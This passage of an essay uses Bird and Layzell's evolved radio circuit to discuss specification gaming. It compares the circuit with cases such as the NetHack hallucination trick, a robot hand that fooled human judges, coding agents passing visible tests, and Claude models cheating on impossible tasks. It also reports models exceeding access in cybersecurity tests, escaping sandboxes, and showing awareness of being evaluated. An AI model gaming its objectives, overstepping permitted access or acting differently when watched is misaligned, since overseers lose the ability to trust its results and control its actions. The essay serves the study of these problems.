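The claim of a "near-perfect" score is a smaller exaggeration. Bird and Layzell published no scores for individual circuits, and their formula does not define a perfect score because it adds the signal's amplitude without setting a target for it. A steady 25 kHz oscillator with a strong output would have scored higher than a weak, slightly unsteady radio, so the formula could still have favoured real oscillators over radios whenever a run produced both.

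## What kind of failure it was and what it shows about AI

### What Layzell wanted and what he scored

Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own steady signal at 25 kHz, but his formula did not check where a signal came from.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish between the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants, the design specification, which is the objective the designer writes down, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does. Here, the ideal specification was an oscillator and the design specification was the formula. For the radio circuits, the revealed specification was a weak signal with a wandering frequency.

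Layzell wanted stable oscillation, and these circuits scored well without producing it, so the case fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. It would fit even if the PCs turned out not to have affected the circuits.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what someone wanted from the experiment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a loophole can be a good sign to a researcher who is only testing how well an algorithm pursues its objective. The radio failed only as an oscillator, and Bird and Layzell were pleased with it as an example of a new sensor.

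### A flawed score or a flawed environment?

Bird and Layzell blame the score, which rewarded amplifiers even if their output was noise. *AI Finds A Way* has a section on flawed objectives, but it puts the radio in its section on weaknesses of the environment.

Two cases from the strategy game StarCraft II illustrate the distinction. In one, researchers gave AI agents points for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. They followed the game's rules, but the objective was flawed because the points did not capture what the researchers wanted.

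In the other case, the researchers did not use those extra points. The agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over and fought for them. The objective may have been fine, but a gap in the environment let the agents meet it in a way nobody intended.

The radio does not fit neatly into either group. A 10-millivolt signal that wandered in frequency would not have scored highly under an accurate objective. The circuits also worked outside the intended rules, since nobody meant the PCs' emissions to be part of the experiment.

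*AI Finds A Way* says its categories overlap somewhat and classifies some borderline cases by how the researchers fixed the problem. It put the StarCraft case in the environment category because the researchers stopped the built-in AI from taking over. If they had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, the case would have counted as a flawed objective. Bird and Layzell describe no fix for the radio, so this rule does not determine its category.

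### What each repair would have changed

One can still estimate from the formula what different repairs would have done, but Bird and Layzell report no experiments with them.

If the radio explanation is right, putting the board in an earthed metal box would have removed the PCs' signals, and the circuits would have lost most of the points they earned for frequency. But the formula would still have rewarded amplified noise, so a run could have ended with a noise amplifier as its best candidate. The shielding would also have been imperfect, because the search needed a PC wired to the board to set the switches and take the readings.

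Suppose he had left the room unchanged and made the score stricter. He could have required at least 100 millivolts, which was already his standard for a successful run, and sampled each circuit for several seconds. The radio circuits would have failed both tests, but a strong, steady 25 kHz signal from outside would have passed. Such a signal is plausible because PCs take their timing from quartz crystals, which are very steady. He would also have had to delay the 100-millivolt rule until the search had found some working circuits, or every candidate in the first generation might have scored zero.

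Removing the points for noise, which the 2002 paper identifies as the flaw, might have had little effect late in a run. Those points helped the search find amplifiers, but once a circuit was picking up a signal near 25 kHz, its score probably came almost entirely from the frequency term.

Neither shielding nor a stricter score tests whether a circuit generates its own signal. One test could be to measure each candidate several times, with different equipment running nearby each time, and keep only its worst score. This would change both the environment and the score. Krakovna and colleagues would count both as part of the "task specification", a term they use broadly to include the training environment and any extra rewards.

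The two diagnoses are compatible, and each covers something the other omits. But the score is probably the better place to start, because a formula that accepts a bad output will still accept it even when no outside signal is involved.

### What designers take for granted

One lesson people draw from the story is that designers leave out of an objective whatever seems too obvious to mention. Layzell, for example, seems to have assumed that any signal above the mains frequency came from the circuit he was measuring.

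*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many similar cases. One evolutionary algorithm designed an excellent optical system, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another, searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, put all the atoms at the same point in space. Experts do not think to rule out such answers because they find them so ridiculous.

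These failures can be seen as ordinary mistakes, and correcting the formula and running the search again often fixes them. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Given a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In this and similar cases, the researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

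But the first correction is not always enough. When the physicists ruled out solutions that put atoms in the same place, the search found one that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In another project, Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers instead of jumping. He then scored them by the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like long poles that toppled over head first and swung that block into the air.

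Layzell's own results are a better objection, because half of his runs with the flawed formula produced real oscillators. A search will not necessarily exploit a loophole in its objective.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a more capable algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one misses. *AI Finds A Way* gives an example from NetHack, a dungeon computer game. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier ones, but it never looked for the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other monsters. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick.

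One example does not establish a trend, but this one suggests that Layzell's success rate is a poor guide to how a stronger search would behave with the same formula.

### Using whatever affects the score

Bird and Layzell conclude more broadly that this kind of search will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". *AI Finds A Way* makes the stronger claim that a system will reach outside its sandbox (an isolated test environment) if it can achieve its goal that way. The Sussex results do not support the stronger claim, because ten runs produced working oscillators, apparently in the same laboratory.

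"Reaching outside" is also a misleading way to describe the radio. As Lehman and colleagues note, evolution has no foresight or intention. Layzell's algorithm contained no information about the PCs and could not search for a signal. The copper tracks were already on the board, and circuits that happened to use them scored better. The radio is therefore very weak evidence for the suggestion in Johnson's essay that an AI would want to escape from its surroundings.

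The experiment is better evidence for a more modest claim, that choosing candidates by their score favours anything that raises the score, whether or not the designer knows about it. This can happen without the system wanting anything, so the claim could apply to many methods besides evolution.

Training a neural network is very different from evolving a circuit of ten transistors, so a language model should not be expected to develop an aerial as the circuit did. Layzell's search acted on a physical circuit, in which a stray voltage could change the result directly. A neural network normally runs on digital chips, which treat a range of voltages as the same 0 or 1, so small disturbances don't affect the result. Training also usually works by calculating how to adjust the network's numbers to improve the score, whereas Layzell's search kept random mutations that happened to help.

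But neural networks do exploit things their designers left out. *AI Finds A Way* describes a project in which researchers trained a network to control the plasma (extremely hot, electrically charged gas) in an experimental fusion reactor. The network kept the plasma stable, partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Any engineer there would have known to avoid it, but nobody had included that rule in the network's training. The team removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it.

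Unlike the radio circuits, this network achieved what the researchers wanted, though in an unacceptable way. But both systems used a part of the equipment that their designers had not meant them to use.

### Would anybody notice?

The experiment also shows that people may not understand what a search has produced. The researchers did not understand the successful oscillators, but an ordinary oscilloscope was enough to expose the radio circuits.

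Rudner and Toner agree that the simplest specification problems usually become obvious before a system is used. They worry more about subtle ones that appear only after a long time or on a large scale. One of their examples is Amazon's tool for rating job applicants, which was trained on the CVs of people the company had previously hired. Engineers took several months to discover that it gave lower ratings to CVs containing words such as "women's". No single rating would have looked as obviously wrong as the radio's oscilloscope trace.

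Sometimes people cannot spot the failure by watching. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was getting better at grasping an object. The system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

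Unlike the oscilloscope readings, the viewers' judgements were the score, so training favoured anything that fooled them. Layzell's circuits earned no points for how they looked on the oscilloscope, so the search did not favour ones that looked right. Adding the oscilloscope's readings to the formula would have improved it, but he would then have needed another independent check.

### Do recent AI systems do the same?

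Programming is a natural place to look for this kind of failure, because developers often judge AI-written code by whether it passes automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was to write the core of an operating system from scratch. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as real use requires.

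All the leading agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues use this gap as their measure of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming in systems trained with rewards. Some of the gap could come from ordinary bugs that the visible tests missed. That makes it similar to the radio, which scored high but was a poor product, and which can be explained without assuming any intent. However, smaller models had larger gaps, which counts against the idea that more capable systems always game their objectives more.

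A different kind of test uses programming problems that have no honest solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, with an instruction against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
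| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

These problems are designed to tempt a model, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it cheats in normal use. A written instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating almost by half, whereas Layzell's circuits could not respond to instructions at all. These models can represent what a user wants, at least to some extent. But Mythos Preview still cheated a fifth of the time with the instruction, so that ability does not guarantee that a model will act accordingly.

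The closest recent parallel to the unshielded circuit board comes from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and the models were online. The people running the tests had assumed that the models were cut off from the internet, much as Layzell had assumed that the signal came from the circuit. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

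In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

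A later model seems to do better on a related measure. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. So a problem in one model may be smaller in its successors.

Such behaviour also seems to be rare in ordinary work. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at a separate goal of the model's own. The radio was similar in that it didn't involve breaking a rule for its own sake either. But a model can recognise a restriction and get around it anyway, which is more worrying than a circuit picking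 up a signal that nobody had ruled out.

Checking these models is also harder than checking a circuit with an oscilloscope, because the models may recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, these readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, it is hard to know how far the improvement in the sandbox tests would hold outside a test.
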